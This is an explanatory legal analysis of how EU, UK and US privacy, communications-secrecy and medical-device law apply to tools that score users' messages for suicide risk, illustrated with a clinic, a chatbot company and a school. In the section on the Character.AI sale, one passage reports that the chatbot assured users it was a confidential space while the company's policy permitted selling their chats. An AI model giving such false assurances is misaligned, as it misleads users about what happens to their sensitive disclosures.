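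The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have been answerable, because the lender did not know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA, which did, would have had no duty to explain it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the Court treated Article 22 as a ban in principle, so it applies even if nobody objects.

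The rules for a risk tool depend largely on what follows an alert. A helpline banner probably has no significant effect, but calling the police, telling a pupil's parents or locking an account probably does. If software triggers one of these steps by itself, Article 22 applies. A decision based on health data then requires explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, and the health-care exception is not enough. A clinic may therefore use that exception to score its patients' messages without consent, but not to let the score alone decide, for example, who loses a place in treatment.

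Human review takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the reviewer actually examines the case. Under European regulators' guidance, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. One useful check is how often reviewers overrule the software. In the clinic example, 53% of alerts were wrong, so a nurse who agreed with nearly every alert would probably be approving scores without reviewing them.

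It is less clear how far the SCHUFA ruling applies to the developer of a risk tool. Bird & Bird's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* explains that the ruling put the Article 22 duty on the credit agency as well as on the lender. But the agency, SCHUFA, was a controller, with its own database and reasons for scoring people. A developer that runs the model strictly on a school's instructions is only a processor, so the duty would stay with the school. A developer that sets the alert threshold itself, combines data from many schools and sends them finished assessments looks much more like SCHUFA.

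### Assessing the harm and limiting the data

Article 35 requires a deployer to carry out a data protection impact assessment before starting processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. Large-scale processing of health data is one of the Article's examples, so all three deployers will normally need an assessment. A doctor practising alone is the usual exception.

The data protection impact assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, set out the risks to the people concerned and list the measures that will reduce them. For a risk tool, it should include how many of the deployer's own users the tool is likely to flag wrongly and what will happen to them. If a high risk remains after the planned measures, the deployer must consult the regulator before the processing begins.

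Data minimisation means using no more data than the purpose requires. With a first filter like the one Swaminathan and colleagues used, the classifier processes far fewer messages. A deployer can also score only recent messages, leave out names, and show a reviewer the worrying passage instead of the whole history. Each of these measures can make the scores less accurate, so a deployer may be able to justify using more text if it can show that the extra text improves accuracy.

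The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, so the controller must choose one and be able to justify it. A tool that only displays a helpline banner does not need to store the score afterwards. A clinic may have to keep an alert in the patient's medical record under national law. Anyone who wants to count the cases a tool missed must keep some unflagged messages to check, and a small sample, stored separately and without names, is easier to justify than an archive of every message.

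The messages that a risk tool collects closely resemble psychotherapists' notes, and storing them carries similar risks. Hackers stole the records of tens of thousands of patients from Vastaamo, a private Finnish psychotherapy provider, and in 2020 a blackmailer threatened to publish what individual patients had told their therapists. Finland's data-protection authority fined the company €608,000 in 2021 for poor security and for failing to report the breach in time.

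### Seeing and contesting a score

A controller must tell people in advance what it will do with their data and why. This is especially important for the school, because a pupil who does not know about the score cannot challenge it.

Anyone may ask for a copy of their data under Article 15, and the controller normally has a month to reply. The copy should include risk scores. In *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017), the Court held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's paper were the candidate's personal data, and a program's assessment of a patient is hard to distinguish from such comments. If Article 22 applies, the person is also entitled to meaningful information about the logic behind the decision, to give their point of view, and to have a human reconsider the decision.

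In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), another credit-scoring case, the Court held that this information must explain how the company actually used the person's data to reach the result, and that handing over a formula is not enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. Explaining a result may be hard with a large language model, because its developer often can't say why it rated a conversation as "urgent". The old logistic regression, with its list of weighted words, is much easier to explain.

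Getting a score corrected is harder than getting access to it, because a record that the model rated a message 0.8 can be accurate even if the rating was a bad judgment. A patient can reasonably ask the clinic to add that a nurse found no danger, and a deployer that keeps "high risk" on file without that note is keeping misleading data. People can also object to processing based on legitimate interests or a public task, and the controller must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

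The right of access also has limits. UK law, for example, lets an organisation withhold health data if disclosing them would be likely to cause serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. The exemption makes sense for a person in crisis, but an organisation could easily overuse it to avoid explaining its mistakes.

### The other people in the conversation

A message such as "my brother tried to kill himself last year and I can't do this any more" contains health data about two people, only one of whom wrote it. The writer can consent to the scanning of their own data but not their brother's. The GDPR's exemption for purely personal activity covers the writer but not the organisation that scans the message.

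The clinic again has the strongest legal position. Family history is a normal part of psychiatric care, and the health-care exception is not limited to data about the patient. Professional secrecy also protects the brother, and generally exempts the clinic from notifying him.

The chatbot company can't ask for the brother's explicit consent, and he is not its patient. For ordinary personal data about him, such as his name, it could argue that its legitimate interests outweigh his. To process information about the suicide attempt, it needs an Article 9 exception, and no obvious one exists unless a national law provides one.

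A chatbot company's best argument is that it can't know in advance whom its users will mention. It could rely on a 2019 case about search engines, *GC and Others* (C-136/17). The EU Court of Justice accepted that a search engine can't check every web page for sensitive data beforehand, and applied the ban on processing such data only within the operator's responsibilities, powers and capabilities, which in practice meant when someone complained. But in *Russmedia* (C-492/23, 2025) the Court was much stricter with an online marketplace where an anonymous advertisement had falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. It held that the marketplace should have identified sensitive advertisements before publishing them, and checked that each advertiser was the person described or had that person's explicit consent. A private chat is different because nobody publishes it, but a company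 that runs software to find references to suicide will find it hard to claim that it can't recognise them.

The problem is greater in conversations between two people. When one pupil writes to another on school accounts, the tool reads both pupils' messages. Facebook's system used friends' comments to assess the person who had posted. If someone writes "my friend wants to die", a tool may give the high risk score to the writer instead of the friend, which breaches the GDPR's accuracy requirement.

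A deployer can reduce these problems, but not solve them, by scoring only what its own user writes, creating no records under other people's names, and removing other people's details before answering an access request. Current law doesn't give a general chatbot a secure legal basis for the remaining processing. Regulators have mostly not addressed this, probably because a strict reading would make it hard to run any chatbot.

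### The confidentiality of communications

A second body of law protects messages because they are private communications, whether or not they contain personal data. The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 requires EU countries to ban anyone other than the users from listening to, storing or otherwise intercepting communications, unless everyone in the conversation consents or a law authorises it. Legitimate interests do not justify interception.

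The EU's ePrivacy Directive originally covered phone and internet providers, and since December 2020 it has also covered messaging apps and web-based email. Facebook then switched off its scanning of European users' private messages for images of child sexual abuse, and the EU passed a temporary exception in 2021 so that companies could resume. The exception covered only child sexual abuse, and no EU exception exists for detecting suicide risk. A messaging company would therefore need the consent of all participants or a national law to scan private conversations for suicide risk.

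The rule affects the three deployers differently. As a party to the conversation, the clinic may read what patients send it. The chatbot company is probably outside the rule, because the directive's definition of a messaging service involves communication between people, and a chat with a machine includes only one person. That argument fails if the company lets several users share a chat.

A school's closed internal email system may fall outside the ePrivacy Directive, which covers services available to the public, but pupils also email people elsewhere, and national secrecy laws vary. The European Convention on Human Rights applies to state schools in any case. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), about an employer that read a worker's chat messages, the European Court of Human Rights held that national courts should have checked whether the worker had been warned, how far the monitoring went,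 and whether something less intrusive would have worked. A school should expect courts to ask the same questions and to consider that its users are children.

These rules still apply when the software runs on the user's device. The directive also requires consent for reading information stored on a person's phone or computer, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person has explicitly requested. A keyboard app that looks for signs of suicidal thinking would need that consent before reading any text.

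### A fine for a companion chatbot

European regulators have not yet brought a major public case against a psychiatric risk tool. The nearest case concerns Replika, a companion chatbot whose US maker, Luka, promoted it as a way to improve users' emotional wellbeing. In 2023 the Italian data-protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, and in 2025 it fined the company €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for processing the data, had given users an inadequate privacy notice, and had no working age checks even though it said the product was not for minors.

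Anyone could have found these basic failures by reading the privacy notice and signing up for an account. Regulators have not yet issued a comparable fine over harder questions, such as whether a chatbot company may score its users' mental state without explicit consent. Companies therefore have clear case law on what counts as health data but few enforcement decisions showing what an acceptable risk tool looks like.

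### Where the UK differs

UK courts don't have to follow CJEU rulings made after 2020, though they may take them into account. This applies to every ruling above except *Nowak* and *GC*. UK regulatory guidance on inferred data has given weight to how certain the inference is and whether the organisation intends to draw it. A risk tool draws inferences deliberately, so its scores are health data under both the CJEU's approach and the UK guidance.

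The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made larger changes, most of which took effect in February 2026. It created a list of "recognised legitimate interests", which an organisation can rely on without weighing them against the individual's interests. The list includes safeguarding children and adults at risk. This makes Article 6 easier to satisfy for a chatbot company or a private school, but public authorities can't use the list for their official tasks, and any organisation processing health data still needs a separate exception.

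A chatbot company could turn to the UK's safeguarding exception to justify scanning messages for psychiatric risk, but the exception fits badly. It covers children and adults who are at risk and unable to protect themselves, and the company doesn't know which adults those are until it has scanned everyone's messages.

The Act also replaced Article 22. Most automated decisions are now lawful in the UK if the organisation tells the person, lets them respond, and offers human intervention and a way to contest the result. The old restrictions still apply to significant decisions that use sensitive data, which include those made by psychiatric risk tools. An organisation also can't take a significant decision by software alone if it relies on a recognised legitimate interest. A company that uses the new safeguarding basis to scan messages must therefore involve a person with real influence over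 the outcome before it calls the police. The UK rules for this use remain close to the European ones.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The EU may soon amend the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The Council, made up of member state governments, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Parliament has yet to agree its own position, which Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), expects in February 2027. The two sides can negotiate a final text only after that. As of December 2026, the present GDPR applies in full.

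The governments have dropped some of the Commission's boldest proposals. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they kept the existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a European network of digital-rights groups, welcomed the removal of a proposed restructuring of Article 22. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the final position, according to Rudl.

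The most disputed part is a new article that treats the use of personal data for AI as a legitimate interest. *AI* (2026), by noyb, Max Schrems's Austrian privacy campaign group, calls this "digital expropriation" and argues that companies could use decades of old chats and posts with almost no limits. The Council's supporters can point to the right to object, which remains, but noyb replies that people already have it. Its criticism seems strong for ordinary personal data, because a company that holds years of conversations would find it much easier to train a model on them legally.

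For health data the change would be smaller. The Council of the EU's compromise draft of May 2026, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), includes a new exception for sensitive data that end up in an AI system "incidentally and residually" although the developer tried to keep them out. The exception does not cover data that people type in as prompts, or sensitive data that are necessary for the purpose. It would not cover a risk tool, which exists to analyse health data and often takes them from prompts. The tool's developer would still need explicit consent or another existing exception.

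Other parts of the May draft would have smaller effects on risk tools. A single EU list of processing that requires an impact assessment would replace the national lists. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, would review the list and an accompanying common template at least every three years. Companies would have to report a data breach to the regulator only if it was likely to create a high risk for people. A leak of suicide-risk scores would easily meet that condition.

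The confidentiality rules would also stay largely as they are. Rudl reports that the governments want to keep the ePrivacy Directive's consent requirement for reading data on people's devices, but add exemptions for purposes such as audience measurement and device security. The exemptions he lists do not include detecting suicide risk.

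## What protects these messages in the United States?

In the United States, the protection a message gets depends mostly on who holds it. Under the GDPR, a risk score is health data no matter who calculates it, but the main US health-privacy law covers only certain organisations. A clinic must keep a patient's message confidential, but the same message doesn't have that protection when the patient types it into a chatbot.

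| | A, the clinic | B, the chatbot company | C, the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main federal rules | HIPAA | Ban on deceptive practices | FERPA, and COPPA for under-13s |
| Main enforcer | Health department | Federal Trade Commission | Education department; Federal Trade Commission for COPPA |
| Can the writer sue under them? | No | No, but some state laws allow it | No |

### What HIPAA covers

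The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) applies to health insurers, the clearing houses that process their claims, and health providers that bill electronically. It also applies to their "business associates", the contractors that handle patient information for them. HIPAA will almost always cover the clinic, although it may not cover a therapist who takes only cash. The developer of the clinic's risk tool is a business associate and must sign a contract that limits what it does with the messages.

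HIPAA lets a clinic use patient information for treatment without asking permission, so the clinic may scan messages to find the urgent ones. The clinic needs a patient's written authorisation to sell the messages or use them for most marketing. A nurse who believes a patient faces a serious and imminent threat may tell someone who can help prevent it, such as a relative or the police.

HIPAA gives extra protection to "psychotherapy notes", which are a therapist's own notes on a session that the therapist keeps separate from the rest of the record. A patient's texts to the clinic get only HIPAA's ordinary protection, and so do the risk scores based on them.

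The rules stop applying once someone has removed the patient's identity from the data. A clinic can do this by deleting 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers and most dates, or by having an expert certify that the risk of identification is very small. A developer whose contract allows it can then train other products on the messages. Removing identifiers works better for columns of test results than for free text, because a message about a small town, a rare illness and a brother's death can identify its writer without containing a name.

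A chatbot company is usually neither a health care provider nor a provider's contractor, so HIPAA does not cover its users' chats, even if they paste in their medical records. If a clinic hires the company to run a chatbot for its patients, the company becomes a business associate and HIPAA covers those conversations, but not its other users' chats.

### Messages on school accounts

HIPAA excludes most records that schools keep about pupils because an older law, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA), covers them. FERPA applies to schools that receive federal education funding, including nearly all public schools. It protects records that a school, or a company acting for it, keeps about an identifiable pupil. An alert in a pupil's file is such a record, and a score that a vendor stores for the school probably is too.

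FERPA mostly controls who may see a record and does little to stop a school from creating one. A school can pass pupils' messages to a vendor such as Gaggle without parental consent, provided the vendor does work that staff would otherwise do, stays under the school's direct control and uses the data only for that work. In an emergency, the school can also share records with the police or a hospital.

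Parents have a right to inspect their child's records until the child turns 18. This helps families challenge a false alarm, but it is awkward for a pupil who wrote about what happens at home.

Nobody can sue a school under FERPA, as the Supreme Court held in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002). The main penalty is the loss of federal funding, which is so severe that the Department of Education has never imposed it.

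Two other federal laws affect whether a school may scan messages at all. Schools often justify scanning by citing the Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000, which requires schools that receive discounted internet access to monitor what minors do online. But the Act does not require them to track any identifiable user. The Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment requires a parent's consent before a school makes pupils submit, in a federally funded programme, to an "analysis, or evaluation" that reveals psychological problems. Scanning messages for suicidal language fits those words fairly well, but Congress was thinking of questionnaires, and courts do not seem to have decided whether the law covers tools that assess risk.

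The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers only children under 13. A company must get a parent's consent before collecting a child's personal information if its online service is aimed at these children or it knows the user is under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, lets a school give this consent for parents if the company uses the data only for education. The FTC's revised rule, which companies had to follow by April 2026, bars them from keeping children's data indefinitely.

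The Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches also applies to public schools. In 2025 current and former pupils in Lawrence, Kansas, sued their school district over its use of Gaggle, partly on this ground. Courts have traditionally let schools search pupils on less evidence than the police would need. But those cases mostly involved a particular pupil whom staff already suspected, whereas a risk tool reads everyone's messages.

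### Broken promises

The main federal check on the chatbot company is the FTC's power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which applies whether or not the company counts as a health provider. If a company promises to keep messages private and then shares them, the FTC can treat the broken promise as deception.

BetterHelp, an online counselling service, is the best-known case. People signing up had to fill in a questionnaire, which included a question about whether they had experienced suicidal thoughts. The company promised to use the answers only for limited purposes such as counselling. According to the FTC, it then gave questionnaire information, email addresses and IP addresses to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising. It also told Facebook which customers had been in therapy before, so that Facebook could find similar people and show them BetterHelp's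 advertisements.

The FTC finalised its order in July 2023. BetterHelp had to pay $7.8 million in partial refunds, stop sharing health data for advertising, tell the companies that had received the data to delete it, and limit how long it keeps health information. This was the first time the FTC had won money for people whose health data a company had exposed.

Cerebral, a telehealth company that offers mental health treatment, agreed to a similar order in April 2024. The FTC alleged that tracking tools on its website and apps had sent data about nearly 3.2 million people to companies including LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok. The data included names, prescription histories and other health information. Cerebral had also mailed advertising postcards to more than 6,000 patients, whose wording appeared to reveal the patients' diagnoses.

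The order banned Cerebral from using health information for most advertising and required it to delete most data that it did not need for care, unless customers agreed otherwise. It set a civil penalty of $10 million and suspended $8 million of it because the company could not pay the full amount. Cerebral also agreed to nearly $5.1 million in refunds, but these were for customers who had trouble cancelling because of its practices, not for the loss of privacy.

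As a health provider, Cerebral had already reported the tracking to the health department as a HIPAA breach, so a clinic can answer to both agencies. WSGR Data Advisor (2024), a law firm's blog, describes a deception charge against another digital health company for misrepresenting its HIPAA compliance.

These cases are a limited precedent for risk tools because both companies had sent data to advertisers after promising privacy. A chatbot company that states in its terms that it scores chats for suicide risk, and does not share the scores, has broken no promise. The FTC could still argue that the practice is unfair, but it would have to show that the practice causes substantial harm that users could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. That would be hard to show if the scores only triggered a helpline banner, and easier if the company sold them.

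### When sharing counts as a breach

The FTC also enforces the Health Breach Notification Rule, which covers companies outside HIPAA that keep personal health records. After a breach, a company must notify the people affected within 60 days. If there are at least 500 of them, it must notify the FTC at the same time. A breach includes the company's own unauthorised sharing as well as a hacker's theft, and the FTC can seek a penalty of more than $50,000 per violation without first obtaining an order. The FTC first used the rule in 2023, against GoodRx, a prescription-discount service that paid $1.5 million after sharing health data with advertisers.

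The FTC revised its Health Breach Notification Rule in 2024 to make clear that it covers health apps. The rule still applies only to personal health records that can draw information from more than one source, such as what the user types and what their watch records. A mental health chatbot that reads sleep data from a phone probably qualifies. A general chatbot that only stores conversations probably does not, however much those conversations reveal. Even when the rule applies, it requires notice only after the information has been shared.

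### The companion chatbot inquiry

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they protect children and teenagers who use their chatbots as companions. It also asked how the companies monitor for harm and how they use or share personal information from conversations.

The agency issued the orders under its power to study an industry, which does not let it punish anyone. Reports from such studies often take years, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), and this study does not seem to have produced one by December 2026. The agency has since gone further, with an investigation that includes the makers of Claude and ChatGPT, as CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported on 30 September 2026. Neither the study nor the investigation has yet given companies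 a rule on scoring users' mental state.

### Washington's My Health My Data Act

States have gone further than Congress. Washington's My Health My Data Act, in force since March 2024, protects personal information that identifies someone's past, present or future physical or mental health. The definition extends to health information "derived or extrapolated from nonhealth information", including by algorithms, so the Act covers a psychiatric risk score even if the message used to produce it never mentioned health.

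The Act also counts inferring health data as collecting it, so a company needs consent to calculate a risk score unless the score is necessary for a product or service that the person requested. The chatbot company could argue that a safe chatbot includes a suicide check, but a user could object that they only requested help with an essay. Because the Act has exceptions for matters such as fraud and security but none for preventing suicide, the company would be wise to ask for consent.

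Sharing health data requires separate consent, and selling it requires a signed authorisation that names the buyer and expires after a year. Users can also demand a list of everyone who received their data and have the data deleted.

The Act exempts patient information covered by HIPAA, school records covered by FERPA, and government agencies and the contractors that process data for them. It therefore adds little protection for messages held by the clinic or a public school, but it applies fully to the chatbot company.

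The state attorney general can enforce the Act, and individuals can sue under Washington's general consumer-protection law. That law covers only injury to a person's "business or property", which courts have read to exclude emotional distress. Someone who paid for a subscription because of a false privacy promise therefore has a better claim than someone whose family learned of their suicidal thoughts. A court can triple the damages, up to $25,000, and make the company pay the user's legal costs.

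Nevada has a similar act, but individuals can't sue under it. California's medical confidentiality law treats apps marketed as mental health services like health providers, and a person whose information an app negligently releases can claim $1,000 without proving a loss. Utah bans companies from selling what people type into mental health chatbots. More states are also passing general privacy laws. *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) lists new ones in Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama that take effect in 2027, and amendments in several states that limit, among other things, inferences about sensitive traits.

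### Consent in a crisis: Crisis Text Line and Loris

Much of this law relies on consent, and the Crisis Text Line case shows how little protection consent can give. In 2018 the charity set up a for-profit company, Loris, which sold software to help customer-service staff handle difficult conversations. Crisis Text Line held a stake in Loris and gave it data from crisis conversations after removing names and other identifying details. Nancy Lublin, the charity's founder, ran both organisations for a time.

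Politico reported the arrangement in January 2022. Crisis Text Line said that the data were anonymous and that texters had agreed, since its first automatic reply linked to its terms of service. It also argued that the money from Loris would help pay for the service. Three days after the report, it ended the arrangement and asked Loris to delete the data. danah boyd, a technology researcher who had supported the arrangement as a board member, wrote that she had been wrong.

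The texters' agreement was weak consent because few people looking for help will open a long legal document, and refusing meant giving up the conversation. Texters could have their data removed afterwards by texting "LOOFAH", but only if they knew about the option.

No US privacy law clearly forbade any of this. HIPAA did not apply because the charity was not billing anyone for care, and the FTC has little power over non-profits. Washington's Act does cover non-profits, but it excludes properly de-identified data, so it might not cover a repeat of the arrangement. A stricter rule could ban selling or reusing crisis conversations for unrelated commercial purposes, even if the texter agrees. Research that improves crisis care is a much better reason to use the data, and a ban would need to allow it.

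### What a chatbot user can and cannot prevent

Someone who uses the chatbot in the running example can limit what the company learns by leaving out names and places, deleting old chats, and turning off training on their conversations if the company offers that setting. In many states they can also require the company to give them a copy of their data or delete it.

Users usually can't stop the company from scoring a message once they have sent it, except perhaps in states such as Washington, where they may still have to sue or persuade the attorney general to act. Chats also lack the legal privilege that generally keeps a patient's conversations with a therapist out of court. Deleting a chat may not remove it. In 2025 a federal court hearing *The New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chats that users had deleted, and the order lasted for months.

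Users also have little say if the company is sold. Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot platform Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put the platform up for auction, along with users' chats. The data covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) reports that the state's release also listed the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. It is unclear what kind of risk the scores measured, but a suicide-risk score could be put up for sale in the same way.

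Bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal data if the company's privacy policy in effect when it filed for bankruptcy prohibited the transfer. Character.AI's policy allowed a transfer if the company was sold. The company had updated the policy on 1 July, while it was already looking for a buyer, according to a Justice Department filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). Meanwhile, the chatbot was telling users who asked that it was "a safe, confidential space" and would share nothing without their permission. Such an assurance might support a deception claim, but the bankruptcy test depends on the written policy.

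Forty-two attorneys general objected to the planned sale of Character.AI users' private chats. Under the terms offered in November, the buyer would not have had to honour requests to delete data, according to *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026), written for Oregon's justice department. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that the court ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data.

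The pressure seems to have had some effect. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2 December 2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winner, with a bid of more than $32 million. The buyer will keep the platform running and receive adults' chat histories, but no accounts or data of users under 18. The court still has to approve the sale, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December. An adult who wrote about suicide on Character.AI has no general federal right to keep those messages out of the sale.

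Congress has not passed a general privacy law. Bills failed in 2022 and 2024, largely over whether a national law should override stronger state laws. The latest, the Republican SECURE Data Act, reached a House subcommittee hearing in June 2026, where the parties split over the same question. Quinlan quotes Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy association IAPP, who called the chance of a law before the end of the year "vanishingly small". Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. A weak national law could leave chatbot users in Washington State worse off if it replaced the state's Act.

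## When does the US regulator treat a risk tool as a medical device?

Whether US law treats software as a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, would probably treat the clinic's risk tool as a device because it warns staff of a possible emergency. The FDA leaves most chatbots alone as long as their makers avoid medical claims. The school's scanner may have no medical purpose, in which case device law doesn't cover it.

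These conclusions are inferences, because the FDA's guidance on software that advises clinicians gives dozens of examples but none about predicting suicide or self-harm.

The maker of a medical device that carries more than a low risk must normally satisfy the FDA that the device is safe and effective before selling it, and must report serious problems afterwards. If a risk tool is not a device, no federal agency has to check its accuracy before a clinic uses it on patients.

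### What the maker intends

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as a product "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in treating or preventing disease. Software can meet this definition.

Depression and schizophrenia are plainly diseases. A developer would have only a weak argument that estimating the chance of a suicide attempt diagnoses nothing. Suicide is an act, and the definition doesn't mention prediction, but "other conditions" is a broad phrase, and a clinic wants the estimate so that it can treat the patient in time. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing for its outside advisers, the FDA counts products that help assess or monitor a patient as diagnostics, even if they don't name an illness.

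Under the US regulation *Meaning of intended uses*, published in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), a product's intended use refers to the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for its labelling. For a risk tool, that is normally the developer. The FDA can infer this intent from the developer's statements, the product's design and the way it is distributed. The law firm Sidley reports in *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021) that the agency added the words about design that year but said they reflected its existing policy.

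A disclaimer helps a developer but doesn't settle whether the FDA will treat its tool as a medical device. If a developer trains a model on psychiatrists' ratings, labels its highest score "imminent risk" and sells it to clinics, it could hardly persuade the FDA that the product is an ordinary text filter.

### The exemption for clinical decision support

In 2016 Congress took some clinical decision support out of the definition of a device. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

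1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a "pattern or signal" from a system that takes measurements.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

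The FDA explains how it reads these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January and had a small correction on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger, lawyers who follow device regulation, note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the FDA revised the guidance without first asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

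### Are messages a signal?

The FDA uses "signal" mainly for measurements of the body taken for a medical purpose, usually with a sensor or a laboratory test. A "pattern" is a series of such measurements. One blood glucose result is ordinary medical information, but the readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern.

Typed messages are probably neither a signal nor a pattern in the FDA's sense, because patients choose the words they send and a chat program doesn't measure their bodies. A tool that reads everything a person types and tracks changes from day to day looks more like continuous monitoring, as in the study of five teenagers before a hospital admission. Even then, the FDA's definition of a pattern requires an underlying signal, which is hard to find in text.

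The FDA treats software as a device if it diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a person coughing or reciting sentences. By analogy, a tool that judged depression from the sound of a patient's voice message would fail this criterion, while one that read a transcript of the message might pass.

### Are they medical information about a patient?

The FDA's definition of medical information covers what relates to a patient's care and what patients and professionals might discuss when making a clinical decision. Symptoms are one of its examples. A patient who tells a nurse about having suicidal thoughts has clearly provided medical information.

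It is harder to say this about the less obvious clues that software finds. The 2022 guidance required the information to be of a kind normally discussed in a clinical conversation. The 2026 version is more flexible, but "well-understood and accepted sources" must still support the information's relevance to care. Clinicians accept that a past suicide attempt is relevant, but no accepted source supports the relevance of the words for "restrooms" and "we work", which the software in the Madrid study weighted heavily.

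In one of its examples, the FDA doesn't intend to regulate a program that predicts cardiovascular disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the program also uses genetic data whose relevance hasn't been established, the FDA treats it as a device. For the same reason, a psychiatric risk tool that relies on the time of day a patient writes, or on word patterns that nobody can explain, could count as a device even if its predictions are accurate.

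### Does a score direct the clinician?

The exemption covers only software for health professionals, whom the FDA defines as people with a licence, registration or certification to provide health care. Nurses, psychologists and clinical social workers qualify, but a volunteer with about 30 hours of training, like those at Crisis Text Line, probably does not. If a crisis line's software has a medical purpose, it may therefore be a device when volunteers read its alerts, even though it would be exempt if nurses read them.

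The software must also leave the decision to the professional. It can offer a list of options, but the exemption doesn't cover a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". Under the 2022 guidance, a risk score for a particular disease counted as such an output, so a tool that produced one was a device. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA deleted that statement from the guidance in 2026.

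The FDA says it will use "enforcement discretion" when only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, but it has not said that risk scores now meet the criterion. Enforcement discretion means that the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against the product, even though they may legally apply. The result for a developer is much the same as an exemption, but the FDA can change its policy without an act of Congress.

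Several of the FDA's examples of enforcement discretion are programs that make predictions. They include the cardiovascular program and one that estimates a patient's risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. In both cases, a professional considers the estimate while planning care. But if the cardiovascular program predicts an event within the next 24 hours, the FDA will regulate it as a device. The FDA will also regulate software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements so that staff can act at once.

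### Can a nurse check the score in time?

The clinic's main problem is urgency. The FDA says that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can't meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's advice. The FDA is also concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions. A hurried professional may follow bad advice, or may overlook a problem because the computer gave no warning.

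The developer can reasonably reply that a nurse who receives an alert about a message can read the message in seconds and form their own view without knowing how the model works. A doctor who receives a sepsis alarm, by comparison, may need to check many test results.

That reply covers only the alerts. A nurse can see when a flagged message is harmless, but cannot see from the alerts that the tool has missed a crisis in another message. In the telehealth system described earlier, staff kept reading unflagged messages, which limited this danger. A clinic that stopped reading them would depend on the software to find emergencies.

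The FDA's closest example is software that analyses a patient's medical information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and alerts a professional. The agency classifies this software as a device, along with software that uses daily readings from heart failure patients to predict hospital admission. The heart failure example gives no time limit for the prediction, so a developer may still face regulation if it leaves the period out of its claims.

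Applied to the clinic, the examples suggest these results:

| What the clinic's tool does | Closest FDA example | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts a nurse to a possible suicidal crisis | Alarm for stroke or sepsis | Device |
| Predicts a suicide attempt within 24 hours | Cardiovascular event within 24 hours | Device |
| Predicts a psychiatric admission from daily messages | Heart failure admission from daily readings | Device |
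| Estimates one-year risk from the patient's history, for a care review | Long-term cardiovascular risk | Probably no enforcement |
| Summarises messages before an appointment, with no score | Summary of patient data | Probably not a device |

The clinic in the running example uses its tool in the first way. The tool is valuable because it cuts the wait for a response from hours to minutes, and that speed also makes it a device.

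Developers of longer-term predictions have less guidance. Gonzalez and Newberger say it is unclear how far ahead software must predict to benefit from enforcement discretion. The FDA's examples leave a gap between 24 hours and 90 days. Psychiatric services often need predictions within that gap because the weeks after a patient leaves hospital are especially dangerous. A developer might claim a one-year prediction and let clinics use it for urgent decisions, but if the product sends instant alerts to a nurse's phone, the FDA could treat them as evidence that it is meant for urgent use.

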